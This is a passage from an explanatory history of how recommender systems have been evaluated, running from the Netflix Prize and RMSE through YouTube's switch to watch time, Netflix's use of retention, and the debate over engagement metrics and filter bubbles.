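If Joe gave *Titanic* five stars, the error is 1.75. With a step of 0.1 and no penalty, one adjustment of the factors raises the prediction from 3.25 to about 3.5. The software repeatedly goes through all the ratings this way. Brandyn Webb, a contestant who called himself Simon Funk, published the method on his website in December 2006, and many of his rivals built on it.

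Some of the factors were recognisable. In Koren and colleagues' model, the first factor ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to formulaic hits. Elaine Rich had written Grundy's traits by hand, so a person could read and dispute them, whereas a customer shown a list of fifty unnamed numbers would not have known what to correct.

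The loss function contains the same squared error that Netflix used to score entries. Contestants could therefore train a model on almost exactly the measure that decided the prize, without having to consider what made a recommendation good.

### Hundreds of models for the last few per cent

BellKor, the team of Koren, Bell and Volinsky, won the first annual progress prize in 2007 with an 8.43 per cent improvement over Cinematch. Its members reported working for more than 2,000 hours and combining 107 algorithms. Combining models helps because they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Amatriain reports that matrix factorisation alone scored 0.8914, a restricted Boltzmann machine (a simple kind of neural network) scored 0.8990, and a blend of the two scored about 0.88.

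Teams made further gains by modelling how films' popularity and people's generosity in rating change over time. Rival teams also merged. On 26 July 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted an entry that scored 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 per cent. Twenty minutes later a coalition called The Ensemble submitted an entry with the same score to four decimal places, the precision set by the rules, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because its entry was earlier.

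The Los Angeles Times' *Netflix awards $1-million prize to recommendation wizards, announces 2nd contest* (2009) reported that some 40,000 teams from 186 countries took part in the Netflix Prize. IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won* quoted Hastings as saying that the company was getting "Ph.D.'s for a dollar an hour". According to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009), Netflix also said the improvement meant twice as much customer satisfaction with its recommendations. Customers had not yet received recommendations from the winning system, so the company was presumably extrapolating.

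Netflix never put the full ensemble that won its $1 million prize into production. In a 2012 blog post, quoted in FlowingData's *why 1m netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012), Netflix wrote that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" of running it. By then, the company's focus had also moved beyond predicting ratings.

Netflix got two useful algorithms for its million-dollar prize, so the common claim that the money was wasted is wrong. They were the two best from the contest's first year, and Netflix put them into its live service after adapting them to handle more than five billion ratings and to update as members added more. Together they achieved about three-quarters of the winning improvement, as measured by the contest. Most of the work after the first year went into further gains that Netflix decided it did not need.

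The last gains may have been so hard to get because little was left to predict. In a 2009 experiment, Amatriain and two colleagues asked people to rate the same films more than once and found that each person's ratings of the same film differed by an RMSE of 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the comparison. Feuerverger and colleagues thought the 10 per cent target was close to the best anyone could achieve with the data.

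Netflix announced a second contest but cancelled it for fear of legal trouble. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had shown that someone who knew a little about a customer's viewing might be able to identify that customer in the anonymous ratings. Since then, companies have had a reason to keep such data private.

### A lower error and a worse first choice

The 1998 results can be reproduced with three films. The person's true ratings are 5, 4 and 1.

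| | Film A | Film B | Film C | RMSE | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 5 | 4 | 1 | | A |
| Model 1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.45 | B |
| Model 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | A |

Model 1 has errors of −0.6, 0.5 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.61, so its RMSE is the square root of 0.61/3, or about 0.45. Model 2 is off by one star on every film, so its RMSE is 1. Model 2 would lose to Model 1 in any contest scored by RMSE, yet it recommends the film the person would like best, because its errors don't change the order of the films. Model 1's errors are much smaller, but they reverse the order of the top two.

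RMSE averages the error over every film in the test, but a list of recommendations includes only the films with the highest predicted ratings. *Recommender Systems* points out that it hardly matters whether the correct rating for a low-rated item is 1, 2 or 3, since the user will never see it. A model can still lower its RMSE considerably by predicting such ratings more accurately.

Experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether models with lower RMSE also ranked films better. In 2008, Koren took films that people had given five stars, mixed each with 1,000 random others and checked where his models ranked it. Small reductions in RMSE went with clearly better positions, which supported the contest's choice of metric. Two years later, he, Paolo Cremonesi and Roberto Turrin compared more methods in the same way and found no reliable relationship between RMSE and ranking. A simple method that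 treated every missing rating as zero ranked films better than models carefully tuned for RMSE, even though it could not predict ratings. Vector similarity had come top in 1998 with the same crude assumption, perhaps because people mostly don't want the films they leave unrated.

### Whose ratings, and of what?

Breese and colleagues warned in 1998 that recorded ratings are a skewed sample. This skew can hide large errors. Suppose a model predicts four stars for every film, and a person has rated four films 5, 4, 4 and 3. The model's RMSE on those films is 0.71. If the same person would have given 1, 2, 1 and 4 to four films picked at random, the model's RMSE on those would be 2.35, but no test on recorded ratings would reveal this larger error.

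Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel could check this directly because Yahoo's music service had asked some users to rate songs picked at random. Those songs got the lowest ratings far more often than songs users had chosen to rate.

The Netflix contest made the task easier still. Contestants knew which customer had rated which film and on what date, and had to predict the score. The best models used which films a customer had rated, whatever the score, as evidence of taste. A live recommender such as Netflix's has the harder task of judging films that the customer has not chosen.

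Recommenders also influence the ratings they are supposed to predict. In 2003 Dan Cosley and colleagues, of the GroupLens group at Minnesota, asked users of their film site, MovieLens, to rate films that they had rated before. Beside some films the site displayed a prediction that was deliberately too high or too low. The new ratings moved towards the displayed number, although users were less satisfied with a system that gave them false predictions. A service that displays its predictions can therefore reduce its measured error without learning anything about its users, because they move their ratings towards the predictions. Netflix's data may contain a similar effect. The average rating rose noticeably from early 2004, and Feuerverger and colleagues list the introduction of a recommender among the possible causes, though nobody knows the real one.

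### Diversity, novelty and serendipity

In 2006, just before the contest began, Sean McNee, John Riedl and Joseph Konstan of the same Minnesota group made the broadest attack on accuracy. *Being Accurate Is Not Enough* argued that the narrow focus on accuracy had harmed the field. They imagined a travel recommender that suggests only places the user has already been. It would be useless, but it would do well in the standard test, where a system scores higher for predicting past choices and lower for suggesting somewhere new. The paper is a short, informal argument with no experiment of its own, but its point about testing is sound because it follows from how the test works.

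The best experimental evidence at the time came from Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and colleagues, including McNee and Konstan, in 2005. They built lists of ten books by weighing each book's predicted appeal against how much its topic differed from those of the books already on the list, and varied the weight on difference from 0 to 0.9. More than 2,100 members of BookCrossing, a book-sharing site, then judged the lists. Measured accuracy fell as the weight rose. But with one of the two recommendation methods tested, satisfaction with the list as a whole rose until the weight reached about 0.4 and then declined, while the other method showed no clear benefit. So with some methods, a more varied list can please people more even though it scores worse on accuracy. The participants, however, were judging the lists before they had read the books.

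Researchers began to treat variety and surprise as aims alongside accuracy. Diversity is how much the items on a list differ from one another, usually measured as the average dissimilarity over all pairs. In an example from *Recommender Systems*, a second *Harry Potter* film adds little to a list that already has one. Novelty is how unfamiliar an item is to the user. A common measure is −log₂ of the share of users who already know the item, so a film that half of them have seen scores 1 and one that 1 in 1,024 have seen scores 10. A serendipitous item is both unexpected and welcome. Suggesting bread and butter to a supermarket customer is accurate but not serendipitous, because the customer already expects it. A random obscure book is usually unexpected but not welcome.

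None of these can replace accuracy as a goal, since a system could score well on diversity and novelty by picking items at random. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up for them, and the right amount probably differs between someone choosing a film and someone looking for a spare part. It's also unclear whether a formula for diversity captures what people notice as variety. Accuracy had the advantage of being one number that everyone computed the same way.

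### The case for a shared number

Amatriain credits the contest's "crisp problem definition" with enabling thousands of teams to work on the problem. Webb, an outsider, could show within months that his method worked, because every entry on the leaderboard was scored on the same test. Judging systems by how well they served users would have required a new study for every claim, and few people outside large companies could have afforded one.

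RMSE on star ratings measures how far a model's predictions are from the ratings people give films after seeing them, so a company can't lower it by getting people to watch for longer. Few people remarked on this advantage at the time. RMSE is among theTargets of large recommender systems that come closest to the early designers' aim of understanding the user, though it covers only a small part of that aim.

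A common metric is less reliable for comparing progress outside the Netflix Prize. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) describes how contestants, over years of competition, lowered the RMSE of even the plainest form of matrix factorisation from about 0.93 to about 0.90. In ordinary research, the people who propose a new method also run the old one it has to beat, and they have little reason to spend years tuning it. When Rendle and his co-authors carefully tuned matrix factorisation on a standard set of MovieLens ratings, it outperformed every newer method reported on that set in the previous five years. The contest avoided this problem because each team tuned its own method and Netflix did the scoring.

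### Later verdicts

Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, compared the field's habits to those of Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary who is said to have relied too much on easily collected numbers during the Vietnam War. Of the 117 papers on recommender systems they examined from two leading artificial intelligence conferences in 2018 and 2019, over 92 per cent relied entirely on offline experiments. Even at the field's own conference, where the organisers invite research with users, almost three in four papers did so.

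They accept that the method is repeatable and works in any domain, and that accurate predictions matter. But they object that several studies have found offline results to be a poor guide to how a system performs with real users, so a few per cent more accuracy may make no practical difference. It can even hurt a shop, if the system recommends what a customer was about to buy anyway and wastes the chance to suggest something else.

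Most researchers have since moved from predicting ratings to ranking. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that this changed less than it seemed to. The title refers to a 2011 blog post in which Amatriain objected that star ratings only give an order. The step from one star to two may not mean the same to a person as the step from four to five, yet RMSE treats them as equal. The paper cites a review of research on evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32 per cent of papers used a single metric and over 70 per cent used three or fewer. It adds that popular software packages can give noticeably different scores for the same algorithm, and that the difference is sometimes larger than the improvement a paper reports.

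They call their paper a provocation and propose no measure to replace the old ones. Their objection applies to any test on historical data, including the now common task of predicting the next item a person will click. A model that does this well has learned to reproduce what people did with the choices an earlier system gave them, and finding something better that they never saw can't raise its score.

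## 2006–2016: clicks, watch time and retention replace ratings

Netflix began streaming video in 2007, while its contest was still running, and no longer had to rely on star ratings. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) explain in *The Netflix Recommender System* that the company could now record what members played, when and on which device, and which recommendations they passed over. Over the same decade, other large services also began to rank items by predicted behaviour.

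### Why companies gave up on ratings

Ratings had always been scarce, and many conveyed little. YouTube reported in 2009 that the great majority of ratings on its videos were five stars, and it replaced the stars with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons the following year.

Ratings could also be aspirational. Carlos Gomez-Uribe of Netflix told *Wired* in 2013 that people rate films like *Schindler's List* above the silly comedies they watch, but may not want a highly rated film on a Wednesday night after work. Someone who gives *Schindler's List* five stars and then plays a comedy may have truthfully answered two different questions, how good a film is and how to spend an evening. Such gaps therefore don't prove that behaviour is more honest than opinion, though engineers often thought they did.

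People rarely change their old ratings, so a profile built from star ratings lags behind their tastes, whereas a viewing record updates whenever they watch something.

Researchers were also losing confidence in rating prediction. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018), an anthropologist's study of people who build recommenders, cites surveys in which lowering RMSE beyond a certain point did not make users more satisfied. At a conference in 2014, Seaver saw Netflix's head of algorithm engineering show a slide with an enormous, crossed-out "RMSE". He also points out that companies had begun to release small software changes weekly or even daily and test them on live users. Behaviour logs suited this routine because every user generated data within minutes, whereas a test based on ratings had to wait for the minority who rated items.

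Companies also had commercial reasons to move away from ratings, which didn't directly earn them money. A service that sells advertising can show more of it to people who stay longer. A subscription service earns the same from a member however much they watch, but nothing once they cancel. A shop earns money when somebody buys.

### Purchases and clicks as votes

Amazon had relied largely on purchases for years. In *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003), its engineers Greg Linden, Brent Smith and Jeremy York described a system for 29 million customers and several million products. GroupLens had compared people, but Amazon compared products, by checking how often the same customers bought both. One common formula for the similarity of two products is:

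similarity = customers who bought both / √(buyers of the first × buyers of the second)

Suppose 400 customers bought a tent, 100 bought a camping stove and 40 bought both. The similarity of the tent and the stove is 40/√(400 × 100), or 0.2. If 10,000 customers bought a bestselling novel and 60 of them also bought the tent, the similarity of the novel and the tent is 0.03, although more tent buyers bought the novel than the stove. Dividing by the square root stops bestsellers from looking similar to everything. Amazon could compute the table of similar products in advance and look up each customer's purchases in it when they opened the site.

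Linden and his co-authors judged recommendations by how often people clicked on them and then bought something, and found that they did far better than banner advertisements or lists of top sellers. A purchase is unusually good evidence of interest because it costs the customer money. But people also buy gifts, and a shop that learns from purchases may keep recommending toys to somebody who has no children.

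Google News had no purchases to learn from, and its stories changed every few minutes, too quickly to collect many ratings. In *Google News Personalization* (2007), Abhinandan Das, Mayur Datar and colleagues treated each click as a vote for a story. They accepted that clicks were noisier than star ratings or purchases, and that ignoring a story was not necessarily a vote against it. In live tests, their personalised methods got on average 38 per cent more clicks than a list of the most popular stories. On a few days the popular list got more clicks. The engineers noticed that those days had a juicy entertainment story, which people clicked on whatever they usually read.

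Clicks and viewing records also required different mathematics, because they contain no low scores. In 2008 Yifan Hu worked with Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky, of the BellKor team, on a version of matrix factorisation for television viewing. They separated two things that a star rating combines. The preference *p* is 1 if a household has watched a programme and 0 if it hasn't. The confidence *c* in that preference grows with the amount of viewing *r*:

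c = 1 + αr

They found that an α of about 40 worked well. A household that has watched a programme once in full (r = 1) therefore has a preference of 1 with confidence 41. For a programme it has never watched, the preference is 0 with confidence 1, since it may simply not know about it. The model then fits its factors to every cell of the grid, blank ones included, and multiplies each squared error by the confidence:

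Σ c (p − x · y)² + a penalty on large values

Here *x* and *y* are the factors for the household and the programme. The formula treats viewing as uncertain evidence of liking. When a household left the television on one channel for hours, Hu and his co-authors gave less weight to the later programmes, because nobody had chosen them and perhaps nobody was watching.

### Facebook's EdgeRank

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006 and explained at a developers' conference in April 2010 how it ordered the posts. Its engineers called each action on a post an "edge", whether somebody created the post, commented on it, liked it or tagged a friend in it. They called the formula EdgeRank:

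score = Σ uₑ × wₑ × dₑ

For each edge *e*, the affinity uₑ is how close the viewer is to the person who acted. Facebook inferred this from behaviour such as messages and visits to that person's profile. The weight wₑ depends on the type of action, with a comment worth more than a like, and the decay dₑ shrinks as the action gets older.

The values in this example are invented, because Facebook did not publish the real ones. A close friend posted a photo yesterday, and nobody has reacted. Its only edge scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.40. A link posted by an acquaintance at the same time starts with 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.10. Three people whom the viewer knows slightly have just commented on the link, and each comment adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.162. The link's total is 0.586, so it appears above the photo.

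EdgeRank, as Facebook presented it, added up reactions that had already happened, whereas the scoring formula on X predicts how the viewer will react. The EdgeRank formula was soon out of date. Facebook's Lars Backstrom said in 2013 that staff had dropped the name and that a machine-learning system now used perhaps 100,000 factors.

The company still publicly justified ranking as a response to overload. In 2013 it estimated that about 1,500 posts were waiting each time a person opened the feed, more than most people had time to read. That year it also announced that good posts people had missed would reappear near the top. It supported the change by reporting 5 per cent more likes, comments and shares on friends' posts, whereas the early filter designers had judged their work by readers' own ratings.

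### YouTube's change from views to watch time

YouTube is the best-documented case of a company changing its ranking objective, partly because the people who made the change were proud of it. When Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations there in early 2011, the system maximised the number of videos people started. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives his account of the problem with this objective. Somebody searching for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The disappointed viewer would then try one video after another, and the system counted every attempt as a success.

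Goodrow wrote to YouTube's leaders in September 2011 under the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". In *Stretch*, their chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Wojcicki and Goodrow describe the resistance he met. Colleagues from Google Search thought a good service sends people to what they need as fast as possible. Views were also the number creators cared about. And YouTube then showed advertisements only before videos, so if people started fewer videos, revenue would fall, at least at first.

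Goodrow argued mainly from an example in which a user searches YouTube for how to tie a bow tie and finds two videos. One teaches the knot clearly in a minute. The other lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but the viewer may or may not be able to tie a bow tie by the end. Goodrow wanted to rank the longer one first, reasoning that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes, or even two, of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video.

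The longer video is better if minutes watched measure happiness, but that was the point in dispute, and a person who is late for a wedding is a clear counterexample. Goodrow's fight example is a better argument. When two videos are both advertised as footage of a fight, the one that people abandon after ten seconds is probably worse. Watch time is fairly good evidence of whether a video delivers what was advertised, but much weaker evidence of which video is better when both deliver and they differ in length.

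He won the argument after six months, and YouTube switched to watch time on 15 March 2012. Daily views immediately fell by about 20 per cent. Creators rang to say that the site was broken, and one told Goodrow that he would have to go back to work to pay his mortgage. According to Business Insider, as many people visited the site as before, and watch time rose.

That August YouTube explained the change to creators in a blog post, *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It admitted that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "Cleavage thumbnails" as an example. YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were "happier with the content they've found" and called the early results very positive, citing fewer clicks, more watching and a longer average view. These results show that the change did what YouTube had designed it to do, but they are not independent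 evidence that viewers were happier. YouTube was also open about wanting to grow, noting that households watched several hours of television a day and that the site had far to go to become "the most important media in more people's lives".

### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012 YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. Efrati reported in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* that this would equal about 20 per cent of the time people spent watching television. Goodrow says the comparison made the target seem attainable.

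Watch time became YouTube's headline metric. Susan Wojcicki, who took over as chief executive in 2014, called it "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else". At weekly staff meetings, Goodrow's name appeared beside the target with a coloured progress bar, and he had said early on that he would resign if the company missed it. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow announced in February 2017 that YouTube had passed a billion hours of watch time a day the previous year, and wrote that the total "represents the enjoyment" of the videos.

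The managers sometimes put other goals ahead of watch time. They stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks the change had cut watch time in the test group by half a percent, but they kept it. After three months the group's watch time had risen above its old level. Many companies stop their A/B tests after a week or two, and would have concluded that recommending these videos was good for watch time.

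According to Fortune (2019), a YouTube spokeswoman said the change was meant to reduce clickbait, while people inside and outside the company said it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. Ranking by watch time can do both. Viewers leave a video with a misleading title once they see through it, which lowers its ranking, but they may watch an outlandish video to the end if it delivers what it promises. YouTube later added satisfaction surveys, and its help pages now say that these help it understand satisfaction, "not just watch time".

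### Predicting minutes with a model built for clicks

In *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, Covington and Adams (2016) and their co-author Emre Sargin described how the system ranked videos by expected watch time. They adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. The model computes a number *x* from what it knows about the viewer and the video and converts it into a probability:

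p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p), which equals e^x with this formula. Unlike a probability, which can't exceed 1, odds can take any positive value, so they can represent a number of minutes.

Ordinary training counts every impression once. The YouTube engineers gave an impression that nobody clicked a weight of 1 and an impression that led to a view a weight equal to the time watched. With *N* impressions, *k* clicks and *Tᵢ* minutes watched after click *i*, a model that gives all these impressions the same *p* minimises:

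loss = −(ΣTᵢ) log p − (N − k) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives ΣTᵢ/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranged, this is:

odds = p / (1 − p) = ΣTᵢ / (N − k)

The true average is ΣTᵢ/N minutes per impression. The learned odds differ only in leaving clicked impressions out of the denominator, which hardly matters when clicks are rare. If 1,000 impressions lead to 20 clicks, each followed by five minutes of viewing, the total is 100 minutes. The learned odds are then 100/980, or about 0.102, and the true average is 100/1,000, or 0.1. The system ranks videos by e^x, without converting it to a probability.

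The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* shows that the same reasoning holds for individual predictions, and tests it on simulated data. When one impression in a thousand was clicked, the model's estimate and the true average watch time were both 0.058. When half of all impressions were clicked, the estimate was 12.6, twice the true average of 6.3.

The error is a factor of 1/(1 − click rate), so it can also change the order of the videos. If people click on one video half the time and watch for four minutes, and click on another a tenth of the time and watch for 25, the second produces more watch time, at 2.5 minutes per impression against 2. But the learned odds are 2/0.5 = 4 for the first and 2.5/0.9 = 2.8 for the second, so the first is wrongly ranked higher. Where clicks are common, the method favours the clickable videos that YouTube wanted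 to demote. The bias is small on a page of thumbnails, where people ignore most of what they see. It would be severe in a feed where videos start playing by themselves. According to the post, such services have adapted the method by predicting something rarer, such as whether viewing time passes a threshold.

The formula also differs from what YouTube told creators in 2012, when it said it favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session. The 2016 model credits a video only for the minutes people spend watching it. Covington and Adams write that they relied on live A/B tests for the final decision, because live results did not always agree with offline results.

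### When is a minute worth the same as another minute?

Engineers working on web search already knew that clicks could be misleading. Kim, Awadallah and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, note that people click on results partly because of their position and captions. A popular remedy was to count a click only if the dwell time, the time between arriving at a page and leaving it, was at least 30 seconds. A single threshold can't suit every page, because 30 seconds is ample for checking a train time but too short to judge a long article.

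Yahoo's engineers tackled this in *Beyond Clicks* (2014). Xing Yi, Liangjie Hong and colleagues wanted to use dwell time to personalise Yahoo's home page, but people spend longer on some formats than others, and longer at a desktop computer than on a phone. Ranking by raw seconds would have favoured whichever formats take longest. They found that the logarithm of dwell time roughly followed a bell curve, so they measured how far each visit was from the average for its format and device:

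z = (log t − μ) / σ

Here *t* is the dwell time, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of log *t* for that kind of visit. They then converted *z* into the equivalent time on an article. For example, suppose a typical slideshow visit lasts 120 seconds and each standard deviation multiplies that time by 3, while a typical article visit lasts 60 seconds and each standard deviation multiplies it by 2. A 360-second slideshow visit is then one standard deviation above average, which is equivalent to 120 seconds on an article.

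The correction compares slideshows only with other slideshows. It would have helped the one-minute bow tie lesson if YouTube had compared it only with other one-minute videos. The correction can't distinguish a reader who is absorbed from one who is confused or has walked away. Yi and colleagues partly addressed this by having the browser report when the page was no longer in front.

### Retention at Netflix

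Netflix chose retention, the slowest of these measures. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that this was a natural choice for its business. All its revenue then came from monthly fees, and members could cancel easily, so they thought that maximising revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value members got. A small change in churn, the share of members who leave each month, has a large effect on how long members stay. At 5 per cent churn, a member stays for 20 months on average, and at 3 per cent, for 33. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than a billion dollars a year.

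Retention provides the strongest commercial case for using behaviour to measure value, because members choose to spend money on the service and can reverse that choice. Still, whether they cancel shows only whether they think the service is worth its price. A member who would have paid three times as much looks the same as one who barely thinks it worthwhile, until one of them leaves.

Retention is also hard to measure. If Netflix tests two versions on two million members each, and half the members in each group are still subscribing at the end, the standard error of the difference in retention is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000,000), or 0.05 percentage points. A difference of 0.1 points would be only just distinguishable from chance. Netflix ran its tests for two to six months, and few changes affected retention enough to detect.

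Netflix therefore tracked hours of viewing as well, because improvements in viewing correlated strongly with improvements in retention. When retention rose in a test but viewing did not, the team assumed the result was chance and reran the test, and the gain usually disappeared. Rerunning the test was a reasonable precaution, and the results are some evidence for the link. But Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also report many changes that increased viewing with no detectable effect on retention. In practice, Netflix was often selecting for additional hours of viewing, even though it earned nothing extra from them.

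They acknowledged that counting hours gives far too much credit to long series, because one decision to start a series can produce weeks of viewing. Counting the number of different titles played may give too much credit to films. They had also considered measuring the time a member takes to start playing something. A shorter time might mean that the suggestions were better, or that the page gave too little information for members to reject the bad ones.

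The team trusted A/B tests over what customers asked for and over its own taste. Customers asked for as much choice as possible, but did better with a few compelling titles. In one case the team compared two lists of programmes similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. The list that looked more relevant, and included the British original, did worse on the A/B metrics than one that leaned towards popular titles. The example shows that people's judgement of relevance is a poor guide to viewing, but it doesn't show which list customers would have been happier to have.

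Personalisation did help less popular titles. By one measure, recommendations spread viewing over about four times as many titles as an unpersonalised list would. In a later study, described in Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?*, Guy Aridor and his co-authors used random variation in the home page to estimate how much viewing the recommender causes. They estimate in their 2025 paper that viewing would fall by 4 per cent if Netflix went back to matrix factorisation and by 12 per cent if it ranked titles by popularity.

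### "Hooking" users

Seaver did fieldwork between 2011 and 2016 with people who built music recommenders in the United States. One of them, whom he calls Mike, was chief scientist of a personalised radio company. Mike said his job was to make sure the music was "awesome". He also said new listeners got the hits, whatever their tastes might turn out to be: "In the beginning, I'm just trying to get you hooked." The company measured every change by its effect on listening and retention.

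Such language was common among the people Seaver met, and he traces part of it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains action by habit and reward. B. J. Fogg founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford in 1998, and in 2014 one of its alumni, Nir Eyal, published *Hooked*, a guide to building habit-forming products. Mike was not quoting Eyal, and Seaver thinks the idea was by then common sense in the industry.

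Seaver calls measures such as daily active users, session length and retention "captivation metrics". Unlike RMSE, they track users' behaviour over time. Developers told him that they wanted to help users, and business staff wanted to capture them. Adopting these metrics settled the disagreement, because if continued use counts as satisfaction, the two groups want the same thing. The makers of Ringo had already inferred satisfaction from continued use in 1995.

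Seaver then compares recommenders with animal traps, drawing on anthropologists who have studied them. A trap is designed around its maker's knowledge of the prey, and it works only if the animal follows the path or takes the bait, so it combines force and persuasion. Seaver uses the comparison to challenge people who defend persuasive design by saying that users act voluntarily, since an animal also walks into a trap unforced.

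The fieldwork is good evidence of how some developers understood their work, and such evidence is hard to get elsewhere because companies rarely publish such remarks. It provides little evidence about listeners, because Seaver did not measure whether anyone used these services more than they wished to, and people also say they are "hooked" on a novel they are enjoying. The comparison with traps doesn't show overuse either, because it fits anything designed with its audience in mind. Seaver accepts this breadth and draws on the anthropologist Alfred Gell's idea that artworks are traps too. He concludes that people should ask what they want such systems for, since they can't expect to live outside all of them.

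### The filter bubble

The best-known public criticism of personalisation in these years concerned how it filtered the information people saw. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser, an American political organiser, described two friends who searched Google for "BP" during the company's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. One saw investment information and the other saw news of the spill. Pariser had also noticed his conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberals.

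Pariser argued that services infer people's interests from their clicks and show them more of the same, which produces more clicks of the same kind. Readers of a partisan newspaper choose it knowing its slant, but people don't choose their filters and can't see what is missing. He feared that if everybody had a different filter, citizens would lose the common facts and the contact with opposing views that democracy needs. Lanier had made a similar argument about software agents in 1995, but by 2011 hundreds of millions of people were using the kind of system he had warned about.

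The evidence is mostly against the strong claim that algorithms seal people off from views they disagree with. Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared the Google results of 200 people in 2013 and found that personalisation changed about 12 per cent of results on average. Seth Flaxman, Sharad Goel and Justin Rao studied the browsing of 50,000 Americans and reported in 2016 that articles people reached through social media and search came from more ideologically divided sources than articles they reached by going straight to a news site. But people also found more material from the side they agreed with less through these routes, and most news reading still began at the home pages of mainstream outlets.

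Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic published the largest study in *Science* in 2015, covering 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. Ranking reduced the chance of seeing news from the other side by about 5 per cent for conservatives and 8 per cent for liberals, compared with what their friends had shared. Users' own choices about what to click reduced it by 17 and 6 per cent respectively. Critics objected that people who state their politics are a small and unusual minority, and that separating the algorithm's effect from the users' is artificial because the feed learns from clicks. Both objections are fair, but reductions of 5 and 8 per cent are too small to show that ranking sealed users off from opposing views.

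There is evidence for a weaker version of Pariser's claim. In 2014, Tien Nguyen and colleagues at GroupLens found that the films MovieLens recommended to a person became slightly more alike over time. This increase was smaller for people who followed the recommendations than for those who ignored them, the opposite of what would be expected from Pariser's loop. Netflix's evidence that personalisation spreads viewing over more titles doesn't show whether each person's recommendations narrow, since a service can recommend different films to different people while showing each person only one kind.

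Pariser objected mainly to tailoring, and his argument would also apply to a system that maximised predicted star ratings. The later complaint about engagement concerns what a system maximises, so it applies even to a list that is the same for everyone, such as the Google News popular list, which outperformed personalised recommendations on days with a popular entertainment story. The remedies can also conflict. If people comment most on posts by political opponents who infuriate them, a feed that ranks posts by expected comments will show them plenty of opposing views.

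## 2016–2023: weighted formulas and surveys as corrections to engagement

By the mid-2010s, a large service could predict many reactions to a post, from a click to an abuse report. Engineers combined these predictions in a weighted sum called a value model. Some companies also began surveying users about individual posts and ranking posts by the answers they predicted. They presented both methods as ways to favour something better than clicks and time spent.

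### Weights as exchange rates

The weights in a ranking formula determine how much each predicted reaction counts relative to the others. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply a weight of 13.5 and a predicted like a weight of 0.5, so a 1 per cent chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a 27 per cent chance of a like.

Usage data can't determine what the rate should be. They may suggest which weights would bring the most people back next month, but a company that adopts those weights has already decided to aim for return visits. According to Milli, Pierson and Garg's *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), employees typically choose the weights, drawing on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement.

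Milli and her co-authors worked out what the weights should be if the only aim were to show people what they would value on reflection. In their model, a system has to rank a better item above a worse one. Each behaviour has a "value-faithfulness" *v*, which is how much more likely the person is to respond in that way to the better item. The system's prediction of the behaviour also contains random error with variance σ². If nobody games the system, the best weights are proportional to:

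w = v / σ²

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a survey answer has a *v* of 3 and a click has a *v* of 1. Few people answer surveys, so the predicted answers have a variance of 6, compared with 1 for clicks. The best weights are then 0.5 for the survey answer and 1 for the click. These weights rank the better item first 87 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the survey alone and 76 per cent for clicks alone. So even a company that cared only about users' considered judgement would have reason to give clicks a large weight.

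The model also covers producers who manipulate reactions, for example with misleading headlines. Manipulation wastes the producers' effort but leaves users no worse off, because in equilibrium both producers manipulate equally and the effects cancel out. This result depends on assuming that each item's value is fixed. In practice, a publisher may respond to the weights by producing less valuable items.

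### Time Well Spent

In 2013 Tristan Harris, then a product manager at Google, circulated a slide deck asking his colleagues to respect users' attention. He later left to lead a campaign called Time Well Spent. It argued that apps competing for people's time exploit psychological weaknesses, and that designers should aim for time people are glad to have spent.

In a 2014 talk, Harris described a different metric used by Couchsurfing, a site where travellers find people to stay with. Couchsurfing estimated how many enjoyable hours hosts and guests had spent together and subtracted the time they had spent on the site. If a host and a guest enjoyed ten hours together and each spent an hour on the site, the total would be 20 − 2, or 18 hours. YouTube, by contrast, was then trying to increase time on its site. Couchsurfing had an unusually easy case because a stay in a stranger's home is a rare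 event that people remember and will review, while a feed shows hundreds of posts a day.

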